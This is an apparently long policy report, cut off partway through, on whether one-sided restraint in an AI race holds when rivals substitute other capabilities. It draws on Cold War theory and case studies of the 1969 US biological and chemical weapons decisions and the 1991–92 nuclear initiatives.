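# Whether one-sided restraint in an AI arms race holds when rivals turn to another capability

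## What one-sided restraint is and how a rival can respond

One-sided restraint, also called unilateral restraint, means giving up, halting or slowing a capability without a binding promise that the rival will do the same. Both superpowers tried it during the Cold War, with nuclear tests, troop numbers and anti-satellite weapons. AI companies and governments now face a similar choice over the most capable AI models. A government that acts alone can act quickly, since it needs no foreign signature or ratification vote. It also takes a risk, because the rival may carry on with the same capability or meet the same need by building something else, and a restraint that looked manageable at the start may become too hard to keep up.

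### Treaties, tacit bargains and invitations

A treaty legally binds both sides, spells out what each must do and usually provides for verification. One-sided restraint does none of this. Informal written agreements, such as a joint statement after a summit, fall in between and carry only a political obligation. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, set out this scale and place what they call reciprocal unilateral measures at its least formal end. These are actions that one rival takes with no written obligation to the other. They include steps meant to lower tension, steps meant to prompt a matching step, and cuts that a state makes because it can do without the weapons, without seeking a particular reply.

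Other writers use a narrower definition. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", on the ground that arms control is a relationship between parties who bargain, though it allows that one state may disarm first to start such a relationship. The dispute is mostly about terminology. For the abstaining side, the practical question is whether it benefits from restraint only if the rival reciprocates. A country loses nothing by scrapping a weapon it considers useless, even if the rival keeps its own, but a country that scraps a useful weapon to prompt mutual cuts is worse off if those cuts never happen.

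In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals could limit their arms without signing anything. His main example was the halt in nuclear testing that the Soviet Union and the United States had each begun in 1958. They had no written agreement or inspection rights, but each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling thought this expectation was the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, signed or not. He suggested that restraint might often be an unspoken proposal in which one side abstains and continues to do so only as long as the other does something comparable. Such a bargain doesn't require trust, but it must be clear, because each side has to read the other's intentions from its behaviour. Schelling expected a halt to all tests to last better than a halt to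 tests at only some yields or altitudes.

Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea into a general account in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes its central claim that arms control rests on "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies, including in their military forces. Both sides can lose a war, so each has a stake in the other's forces being safe from surprise attack and false alarm. Jervis also identifies where the argument weakens. In what he calls the spiral model, wars grow out of mutual fear, so restraint should calm a rival, but deterrence theory traces wars to states that fail to look strong enough, in which case restraint may tempt a rival. His examples are the war of 1914, which threats and insecurity helped to cause, and the war of 1939, which followed conciliation. A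 government deciding whether to abstain therefore has to judge, at the risk of being wrong, what kind of rival it faces.

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, was more hopeful about changing the rival's mind. In The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argues that if every hostile move in the Cold War drew a hostile reply, peaceful moves might draw peaceful ones. He named his plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints his ground rules. A government should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite a reply in some form. It should spread its steps over different fields and places, keep them up for a long time even if no reply comes, and take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.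 The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should also be small enough to reverse without endangering security, yet large enough to convince.

Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two stricter strategies. Under tit-for-tat, a government takes one cooperative step without explicitly inviting a response, and takes another only after the rival reciprocates. Under conditional reciprocity, it states its terms in advance, for example by offering to take 100 warheads off its missiles if the rival does the same or something equivalent. Quantitative studies they cite found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single unexplained gesture does not overcome bureaucratic inertia on the other side. But they conclude from their own review of Cold War cases that conditional reciprocity worked best. Specifying the desired response was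 more useful when a government depended more on getting one.

President Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests is the favourite example of GRIT, but it is less clear-cut than GRIT's admirers suggest. Kennedy announced in June that the United States would stop these tests. Within five days, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests soon followed. But Kennedy's halt applied only as long as the Soviet Union did not test in the atmosphere either, so Bunn and Holloway's reading makes it conditional reciprocity. Accounts also differ on whether Osgood had any influence. The Belfer Center article says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said much later that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond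 the speech. The Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier, had also given both leaders their own reasons to want calm.

### The rival's four responses

A rival that sees the other side abstain can reciprocate, do nothing, respond in kind or substitute.

A rival can reciprocate by limiting a different weapon, as Khrushchev's bombers show, but reciprocation is harder to arrange when the two arsenals differ. When the Carter administration wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation, the Soviet Union had no such bomb to give up. Washington asked for concessions in other areas. Moscow proposed that both sides renounce neutron bombs, which Washington rejected as inadequate.

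A rival that does nothing neither matches the restraint nor exploits it. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and as a step that economic conditions had forced on Moscow, and it did not respond cooperatively.

In an in-kind response, the rival continues or expands the capability that the other side has given up. This can happen without a new decision if the rival already has a programme and keeps it going. In 1985 Gorbachev extended a Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests and asked the United States to join it. The Reagan administration, which had kept its programme going, tested an anti-satellite weapon that same year.

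Substitution means meeting a military or strategic need with a different capability from the one under restraint. In a crude example from the First World War, Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres because the rules in force banned poison gas only when armies delivered it in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this method was technically allowed. The abstaining side can substitute too. From 1966 to 1979, American presidents did not increase the number of long-range missiles, but during that time the United States fitted missiles with several warheads that could each strike a separate target. Bunn and Holloway do not count this as restraint, because the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union did not fall.

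Substitution is the hardest of the four responses to prepare for. A government that gives up a weapon has built or planned it, so it usually has some idea how it would cope if the rival kept the same weapon. It may have no idea how to cope with whatever the rival builds instead.

### The prisoner's dilemma and a test for restraint

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of why restraint is difficult. Two countries each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds it, both save money and are safer than if both had it. But building looks better to each country whatever its rival does, because it brings an advantage if the rival abstains and keeps the country from falling behind if the rival builds. Both therefore build the weapon and end up worse off than if neither had. Each would gladly accept mutual restraint, but neither has a reason to hold back first.

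War offers some evidence that states behave like this. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." But his evidence concerns conduct during fighting, when the pressure to retaliate is greatest. States running weapons programmes in peacetime have more time to wait and see.

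In some situations, too, the dilemma does not apply, because abstaining is worth more than the advantage it forgoes. A simple test helps to pick these out. The test is this report's own device and does not come from the arms control literature. Restraint stays worthwhile while

B ≥ (1 − s) × L

Here B is the benefit of abstaining, such as money saved, accidents avoided or a danger removed. L is the harm from the rival's move, whether the rival responds in kind or substitutes. It excludes any harm the rival could have done just as well if the restrained side had kept its weapon. The offset, s, is the share of L that the restrained side can counter with its other forces or means, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

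Suppose, for illustration, that B is 3 and L is 10. With an offset of 0.8, the remaining harm is 2, which is less than B, so the restraint holds. If the offset drops to 0.5, the remaining harm is 5, and the restraint fails. The break-even point is an offset of 0.7. The restraint fails in the second case because the abstaining side has weaker forces left to respond with, even though the weapon is the same. A rival's substitution can have the same effect as a cut in those forces, because a government may have an offset of 0.8 against the weapon it gave up and a far lower one against the replacement.

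Governments cannot observe these quantities directly. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list deliberate misrepresentation and imperfect intelligence among the uncertainties that complicate arms races, and both directly affect estimates of L. The benefit, B, can also depend on what the rival does. Schelling thought that building slow-reacting forces, designed to survive an attack rather than launch one, might be a sensible policy for a country acting alone, but would be worth more if the enemy did the same. For a one-sided decision, B should include only what the country gains if the rival does not respond.

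### Whether restraint lasted and whether it changed the rival

People who argue about restraint often confuse whether it lasted with whether it changed what the rival did. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), critics of American nuclear programmes have claimed for decades that if the United States held back, other nuclear powers would too. Even if that claim about rivals were false, a given act of restraint might still have been worth keeping for its own sake.

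The Cold War cases show no consistent link between whether a rival reciprocated and whether the restraint lasted. The United States did not respond to Khrushchev's troop cuts, and he publicly abandoned the latest of them in 1961, under pressure over Berlin and a growing American missile budget. Eisenhower stopped American nuclear tests in 1958, some months after the Soviet Union stopped its own, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed. Carter never got the concession he wanted over the neutron bomb, but the United States still did not go ahead with its planned deployment in Germany.

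The Soviet anti-satellite halt lasted and eventually led the United States to restrain itself too, unexpectedly through Congress. The Soviet Union kept to the halt after the American test of 1985, though its offer would have looked like a failure at the end of that year. In 1986 Congress went against the administration and cut off money for tests against objects in space, on condition that Soviet restraint continued. It kept some version of the ban until 1995.

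### The AI terms, and whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A company trains such a model by adjusting a vast number of internal settings against large amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training and inference both depend on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A pause stops the training of more capable models, while pacing only slows it. A company can do either and still sell the models it already has. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that frontier research, training and inference all currently rely on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain AI a point of leverage. He also distinguishes two ways a developer can hold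 back alone. It can "burn a lead", using the time by which it is ahead for safety work, or drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind.

Carlsmith doubts that the AI race has to be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if the rival does, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, so each will cooperate if he expects the other to.

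How far this helps depends on what a government thinks of its rival, as a small extension of Carlsmith's example shows. The extension scores extinction at 0 and a world led by the government's own country at 1, and assumes that mutual restraint, if humanity survives, leads to an outcome halfway in value between its own leadership and the rival's. Rushing alone then scores 0.5. A government that scores a rival-led world at 0.5 gets 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, from mutual restraint, so it should hold back if the rival does. A government that thinks a rival-led world is no better than extinction gets only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so it should rush even if the rival has stopped, which restores the prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith adds the harder case of a government that does not believe in the extinction risk at all. It will rush whatever the other side does, and would not want a mutual slowdown even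 if offered one.

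## The United States gives up biological weapons and stops making chemical weapons, 1969

In 1969, President Nixon gave up US biological weapons and asked for plans to dispose of the stockpile. The United States also stopped making new chemical weapons but kept the ones it had. The Soviet Union went on making both. The biological renunciation is still in force, while the chemical halt ended in 1987. Both cases involved the same two countries, so something else must explain why only the biological renunciation lasted.

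### The policy review

The biological weapons programme was working when Nixon ended it. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the Army had spent about 25 years building an arsenal and was storing filled munitions by the late 1960s.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had opposed the programme for years. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting an Army laboratory in 1963 and asking why the Army made anthrax. His guide answered that as a strategic weapon it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson took this as a reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap weapon of comparable power would mainly help other countries. The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966) reports that by then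 he was arguing in public that American policy could only stimulate other countries to arm themselves in the same way.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defence, started the review in the spring of 1969 by asking Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, for an immediate study. Laird wanted to end the biological programme. As a congressman he had watched its budget grow, and he hoped that closing it would deflect some of the protest over Vietnam. He also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the review's documents, he complained that it lumped two separate programmes together. Officials who assessed the programmes separately could keep one and drop the other.

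National Security Council staff found no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on either kind of weapon. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, so Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. Meanwhile, he asked Meselson, a former Harvard colleague, for a paper. Meselson and the chemist Paul Doty held a private conference, and in September Meselson recommended that the United States end its biological weapons programme. He also wanted it to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets countries possess them.

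Kissinger's staff set out three options in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for a meeting on 30 October. The United States could keep a full biological arsenal, keep only agents that incapacitate, or keep only research. By then most officials favoured research for defence alone, as Laird's office had recommended. The staff thought deterring a biological attack with biological weapons was "doubtful at best", and they questioned whether anyone could control the weapons' effects. They also noted that, with a research base and a production plant in readiness, the United States could quickly start making agents again.

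Accounts differ on what the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted. By one later account, Laird met them twice a week during 1969 and found no officer opposed to ending the biological programme. They asked only that defensive research continue and that the chemical arsenal stay, and the final decision met both conditions. But the talking points warned that the Chiefs might want to keep lethal biological agents for deterrence and incapacitating ones for use against targets such as landing areas. The Chiefs may have given up in private a position they still defended in writing.

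### What Nixon renounced, and what he kept

The National Security Council met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the president hesitated little once the matter reached him.

Kissinger recorded the decision the same day in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would give up all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating, even in reply to a biological attack. It would limit itself to defensive research, such as work on immunization, though this could include studying offensive agents to learn what defences were needed. The defence secretary would recommend how to dispose of the weapons stocks. The United States would also support a British draft treaty banning biological warfare.

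On chemical weapons, Nixon promised only that the United States would never use them first, extending an existing promise on lethal agents to cover incapacitating ones. The United States kept its chemical programme to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed, and most overseas stockpiles could stay where they were. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

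The announcement did not address toxins, the nonliving poisons that living organisms produce. For some months the Army disagreed over whether they were chemical or biological, and work on them continued. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970), arguing that the United States would lose nothing important by grouping toxins with biological weapons and would help to rule out disease as a weapon of war. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February. The Army finished destroying its biological stocks in 1973.

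Nixon also addressed the risk of cheating. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he promised that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", and said that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

### Whether nuclear weapons made biological ones dispensable

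A common explanation for the decision, supported by good evidence, is that the United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. The Joint Chiefs thought biological weapons were of little use compared with the nuclear arsenal, and the administration concluded that nuclear weapons could counter any biological threat. In terms of the earlier test, the nuclear arsenal provided a high offset, s.

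But if having nuclear weapons were enough to make a lesser weapon dispensable, Nixon should have given up chemical weapons too, and he kept them. According to the talking points, preparing to answer an all-out Soviet chemical attack in kind would cost $2–3 billion or more and require at least three times the existing overseas stocks. Laird's office thought such a build-up redundant because nobody could leave nuclear weapons out of the calculation.

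Chemical and biological weapons differed in whether retaliating in kind would achieve anything. Troops under chemical attack have to fight in masks and heavy suits, which slow them down. An army that can retaliate with chemicals forces the attacker's troops into the same gear. Disease takes days to develop, so biological retaliation could not offset the attacker's advantage during a battle. Kissinger's staff asked whether chemical retaliation offered a "middle option" between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. They left that question open, but they had already more or less concluded that biological retaliation did not offer one.

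Politics explains the timing of Nixon's decision in November 1969 better than nuclear weapons do. The United States had had nuclear weapons for more than twenty years, which can explain why it sacrificed little by the decision but not why Nixon acted when he did. A year earlier, a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had gone wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. The use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam was drawing criticism at home and abroad, and in August 1969 the Senate had voted 91–0 for restrictions on chemical and biological weapons. Tucker suggests that Nixon may have hoped to deflect criticism of the war while keeping the option to modernize the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon.

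The fear that other countries would acquire a cheap weapon explains why Nixon made the decision public and supported a treaty. Quietly closing the programme would have saved the same money but would not have discouraged them. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer states that biological weapons were not worth having, but he thinks this message was misleading. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon warned of global epidemics and uncontrollable consequences. Tucker answers that American field trials had shown the weapons' effects to be fairly predictable, and that none of the stockpiled agents spread from person to person. Kissinger's own briefing papers contain doubts about whether the effects could be controlled, which suggests that officials may have believed more of the public case than Tucker allows.

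The fear may have been exaggerated. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man’s Atomic Bomb* argues that biological weapons could do unacceptable damage but that a state cannot count on them to do it, so they make a poor strategic deterrent. A government might still want them, and the United States had to worry about what other governments believed.

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, as the National Security Archive points out, so nobody can settle how much each motive counted. The nuclear argument and the cheap-weapon argument depend on each other, because the country with the strongest nuclear arsenal had the most to lose if others could get similar power at low cost. It could benefit from abstaining even if Moscow did nothing in return, since the hoped-for gain was restraint by third countries.

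### The convention and Biopreparat

In the autumn of 1969 the Soviet Union was promoting a single ban on both chemical and biological weapons at the United Nations. In 1971 it agreed to negotiate a ban on biological weapons first, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States and Britain. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons.

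The convention has no inspectors. It allows members to keep biological agents in amounts they can justify for peaceful or protective work, and a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1969 Nixon had said he would seek the "necessary safeguards" in the British draft. The final treaty contained few, and Western governments accepted it partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. Later attempts to add inspections failed. The best known failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that negotiators had worked on for years.

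The Soviet Union, which had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization for drugs and vaccines, to develop new weapons in secret. Reports commonly put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000. These figures come largely from former insiders and include people doing ordinary medical work, so they are a poor guide to how many worked on weapons. Even a fraction of that number would make it a very large secret programme. The army also ran its own laboratories.

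This was a large-scale, in-kind response, and it breached a treaty that Moscow had helped to write. American analysts had suspicions by the mid-1970s, but Washington took a long time to confirm the breach. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. When the United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson himself found this explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and showed that the anthrax had spread through the air from the military site.

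People who had worked in the programme provided proof of its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organization. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately the next year. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence and ordered it to end. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States that year and gave the fullest account. Pasechnik defected fifteen years after Biopreparat was created, a delay that is hard to reconcile with Nixon's assurance that intelligence would guard against surprise.

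### Why the renunciation survived the discovery

The United States kept its word even when it believed the Soviet Union was breaking the ban, so its restraint before 1989 is hard to explain by ignorance alone. By the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological programme, though it did not know the programme's size. The administration had little enthusiasm for arms control and was spending heavily on other weapons, yet it funded biological defence and made no attempt to rebuild the biological arsenal.

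It would have gained little by doing so. American biological weapons could not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, because owning such weapons does not make people immune. The harm from a Soviet attack would have been much the same whether or not the United States had kept its stockpile, so that harm does not count towards L. By abstaining, the United States lost the ability to retaliate in kind and took on any extra danger from a Soviet expansion caused by the renunciation. Officials had judged the loss of that ability to be small in 1969 and had no new reason to rate it higher.

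The treaty made the decision harder to reverse. To rebuild the arsenal, the United States would have had to withdraw from the convention or break it, and it would have lost its case against Moscow. By the time Pasechnik supplied proof of Soviet violations, the Cold War was ending and private pressure on Gorbachev looked more promising than a new weapons programme. The Soviet collapse then removed much of the reason to reconsider.

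The nuclear offset had a weakness that nobody tested. A president can threaten nuclear retaliation only against an attacker he can identify. Tucker observes that the silent, delayed effects of biological weapons suit them to sabotage, and that doctors might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. The offset was probably high against an open Soviet attack on American cities, but much lower against a secret release. A biological arsenal would have had the same problem, so this was a reason to improve detection and medicine, not to resume production.

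### Whether the United States encouraged the Soviet expansion

Historians disagree about whether American actions made the Soviet programme larger. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had contributed to its growth by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, they would have seen the renunciation as a trick and their own expansion as a response.

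Other critics blame the renunciation itself. Opponents complained at the time that the United States was limiting its programmes with no way to inspect anyone else's. Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, called the decision naive and one of the great political failures of recent times, because the Soviet Union and others went on developing the weapons. When one state abstains, its rivals have a chance to gain an advantage, and a treaty without inspectors makes it easier for them to do so in secret.

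These explanations conflict, because Soviet leaders would have seen a chance to take the lead only if they believed the renunciation, and the false reports would have frightened them only if they thought it was a sham. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon, which fits Garthoff's account better. But Alibek was still a student when the leadership approved the expansion, so his account is better evidence of what people in the programme thought afterwards than of why it grew. Soviet officials also had reasons for doubt that did not depend on double agents. The American decision still allowed some research on offensive agents, and Kissinger's staff had privately valued the option to resume production.

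A third explanation is domestic. Leading Soviet biologists, including Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, wanted to catch up with the West in molecular biology and found that the military would pay for it. Since the programme was also four decades old by 1969, it would probably have continued, and quite possibly grown, whatever the United States did. The disinformation may have added to it, but nobody has shown by how much.

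Tucker rejects Regis's verdict as too harsh. He thinks many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. This is a guess, and there were exceptions such as Iraq, which signed the convention in 1972 but built biological weapons in the 1980s. Still, the renunciation helped produce the convention within three years, and Meselson had most wanted to discourage third countries.

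### The chemical halt and its end

The chemical halt was a looser commitment from the start. The United States stopped producing lethal chemical munitions in 1969, but Nixon had not promised this in his November decision, in which he renounced first use and kept the arsenal. The halt was partly a wait for a better weapon, since Laird's office had recommended limiting the programme to research on binary munitions until these were ready. They keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until use, which makes them safer to store and handle.

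The wait lasted longer than the Pentagon wanted. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* records that senior officials under President Ford discussed the budget for a binary production plant. A National Security Council staff paper from those years discussed whether to make the new weapons or seek an international agreement, and warned that no limit on chemical weapons could be reliably verified. Congress then barred binary production unless the president certified that it was essential to the national interest.

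Reagan gave that certification in 1982. Congress refused to fund production for three years running, even though Vice President Bush twice broke Senate ties in favour of it. In 1985 Congress agreed, on conditions that included NATO support and a delay before final assembly. Production began in December 1987, eighteen years after the halt.

Gorbachev had announced that April that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, yet the United States resumed making them some months later. Congress had approved the money two years earlier, and Washington could not check Gorbachev's claim. The Soviet Union had also added to its stockpile during the American halt. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest declared stock in the world.

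Nixon said in 1969 that the United States needed chemical weapons to deter chemical attack, and this reason for keeping the arsenal later became a reason for adding to it. Officials had to keep asking whether the existing weapons were good enough. Old munitions leaked or no longer fitted the guns in service, while Soviet forces continued to train for chemical war. The Pentagon believed that the offset against a Soviet chemical attack was falling each year. Opponents in Congress replied that the existing stocks and the nuclear arsenal were enough, which was close to what Laird's office had said in 1969 about an all-out chemical build-up. The two sides disagreed about the size of s, and the Pentagon prevailed in 1985.

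No such argument could start over biological weapons, because the United States had declared that it did not need any, and a larger Soviet arsenal, though alarming, did not make an American one more useful. From 1975 the convention also forbade the United States to make biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol, which it ratified that year, left it free to make chemical weapons and keep them for retaliation.

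American binary production lasted less than three years. In June 1990 Bush, now president, and Gorbachev agreed that both countries would stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That agreement never took effect, but the United States stopped production anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It banned the weapons altogether and set up an international body to inspect declared sites and, if a member asks, suspected ones. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical stockpile in 2023.

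## The United States withdraws tactical nuclear weapons and stops nuclear tests, 1991–1992

President George H. W. Bush, who as vice president had broken Senate ties in favour of new chemical weapons, ordered a one-sided withdrawal of most American tactical nuclear weapons in September 1991. These are short-range weapons that armies and navies would use in battle. Moscow responded with its own cuts within eight days. A year later Congress made Bush accept a halt in nuclear tests; Moscow had already stopped its own.

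Both restraints have lasted for more than thirty years, but neither is secure. Russia kept far more tactical weapons than the United States did, and the US Navy is developing a successor to a missile that Bush removed from its ships. In October 2025 President Trump ordered new nuclear tests after Russia tried out two weapons that the test halt did not cover.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

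Bush announced the withdrawal on television on 27 September 1991. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,000 weapons. It would also take tactical weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, which normally carried about 500 of them. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same and named the weapons he meant, but the United States would go ahead without waiting for an answer.

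Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to match the main American steps and to include nuclear mines and anti-aircraft warheads in the cuts, which the United States no longer had in service. After the Soviet Union broke up, Boris Yeltsin renewed the promises for Russia in January 1992 and said what share of the remaining weapons he would destroy. These three sets of promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

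| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirms, and says production has stopped |
| Nuclear mines | None in service | Destroy all | Confirms |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
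| Anti-aircraft warheads | None in service | Withdraw to storage, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft | Keep, though NATO soon halved the stock in Europe | Offers to store them if the United States does too | Destroy half |

Neither side signed anything, and neither could inspect the other's stocks.

Some American tactical nuclear weapons were worth giving up whatever Moscow did. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked his staff to study how useful such weapons still were. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the study recommended eliminating nuclear artillery. The shells were expensive and prone to trouble, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's policy staff under Paul Wolfowitz strongly disagreed with the recommendation. But by then Germany had reunited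 and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so shells stationed in western Germany could hit only Germany itself or neighbours that were no longer enemies.

Bush acted when he did because an attempt by hardliners to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 had persuaded him that Soviet instability was a serious danger. Thousands of Soviet tactical warheads, many of them small enough to steal, were in republics that were about to become independent. Bush could not order those warheads back to Russia, but he could make it politically easier for Gorbachev to do so.

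This was the largest gain he hoped for, and it depended entirely on the Soviet reply. Soviet officials had similar worries, so they replied quickly. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe the reply as immediate and positive. They write that a small team from the defence and foreign ministries prepared it, for reasons that closely matched Washington's. By May 1992 Russia had moved the tactical warheads in the other republics to its own territory.

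Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s, but civilian officials in the defence secretary's office insisted on keeping many of the naval warheads in storage as a hedge. Sokov and Potter note that some of these officials later contributed to the nuclear policy reviews of George W. Bush and Donald Trump.

### Why Russia kept so many tactical weapons

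Nobody outside the Russian government knows how fully Russia kept its promises. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 run from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000. Russia says it has since cut the stockpile by three-quarters. By 2004, American officials were complaining that Russia had not fully carried out its promises, particularly on the army's warheads. Most estimates now put Russia's stockpile at between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, while the United States has about 200, all aircraft bombs and about half of them in Europe.

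During the Cold War NATO relied on tactical nuclear weapons because it doubted that it could stop Soviet tank armies without them. After 1991 Russia had the weaker conventional forces. It had lost its allies and much of its army's funding, and the war in Chechnya showed how badly its troops could perform. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia into withdrawing from Kosovo without a ground invasion, and Russian planners worried about facing the same kind of campaign. That summer Russian forces held an exercise in which they practised limited nuclear strikes to halt a conventional attack. Russia's military doctrine of 2000 allowed it to use nuclear weapons against a large conventional attack if its national security was at stake.

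The United States had replaced nuclear shells with accurate conventional weapons. Russia could not afford enough of these, so it met the same military need with nuclear weapons it already had. Russia would probably have kept many of them whatever Bush did in 1991, because it was responding more to American conventional strength than to American nuclear restraint.

The United States could tolerate this for a long time. In the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft used guided bombs to destroy bridges, bunkers and tanks, the kinds of targets that planners had once assigned to tactical nuclear weapons. A president could order such attacks without starting a nuclear war or contaminating an ally's territory. The United States also kept its long-range nuclear forces, and few people in the 1990s expected a war with Russia. In the earlier test, the offset, s, looked high. The Senate was more concerned,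 and when it approved the New START treaty on long-range weapons in 2010, it told the president to seek talks on tactical ones, but Russia was not interested.

The offset was high for only some of the ways Russia could use these weapons. Precision bombs can destroy an armoured division, but they cannot stop a losing government from firing one small nuclear weapon to frighten its opponents into a ceasefire. NATO's conventional superiority might make such a strike more tempting, because Russia would have fewer other ways to avoid defeat. Western analysts call this idea "escalate to de-escalate" and disagree about whether Russia really plans for it. American officials took it seriously enough to reconsider what Bush had given up.

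### The nuclear cruise missile returns

The missile was a nuclear version of the Tomahawk. The Navy first deployed it in the mid-1980s, and it had a range of 2,500 kilometres, according to Naval Today's *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes* (2026). The Navy had taken it off ships and submarines by mid-1992. The warheads stayed in storage until a 2010 policy review called them redundant, and the Navy finished retiring the missile in 2013.

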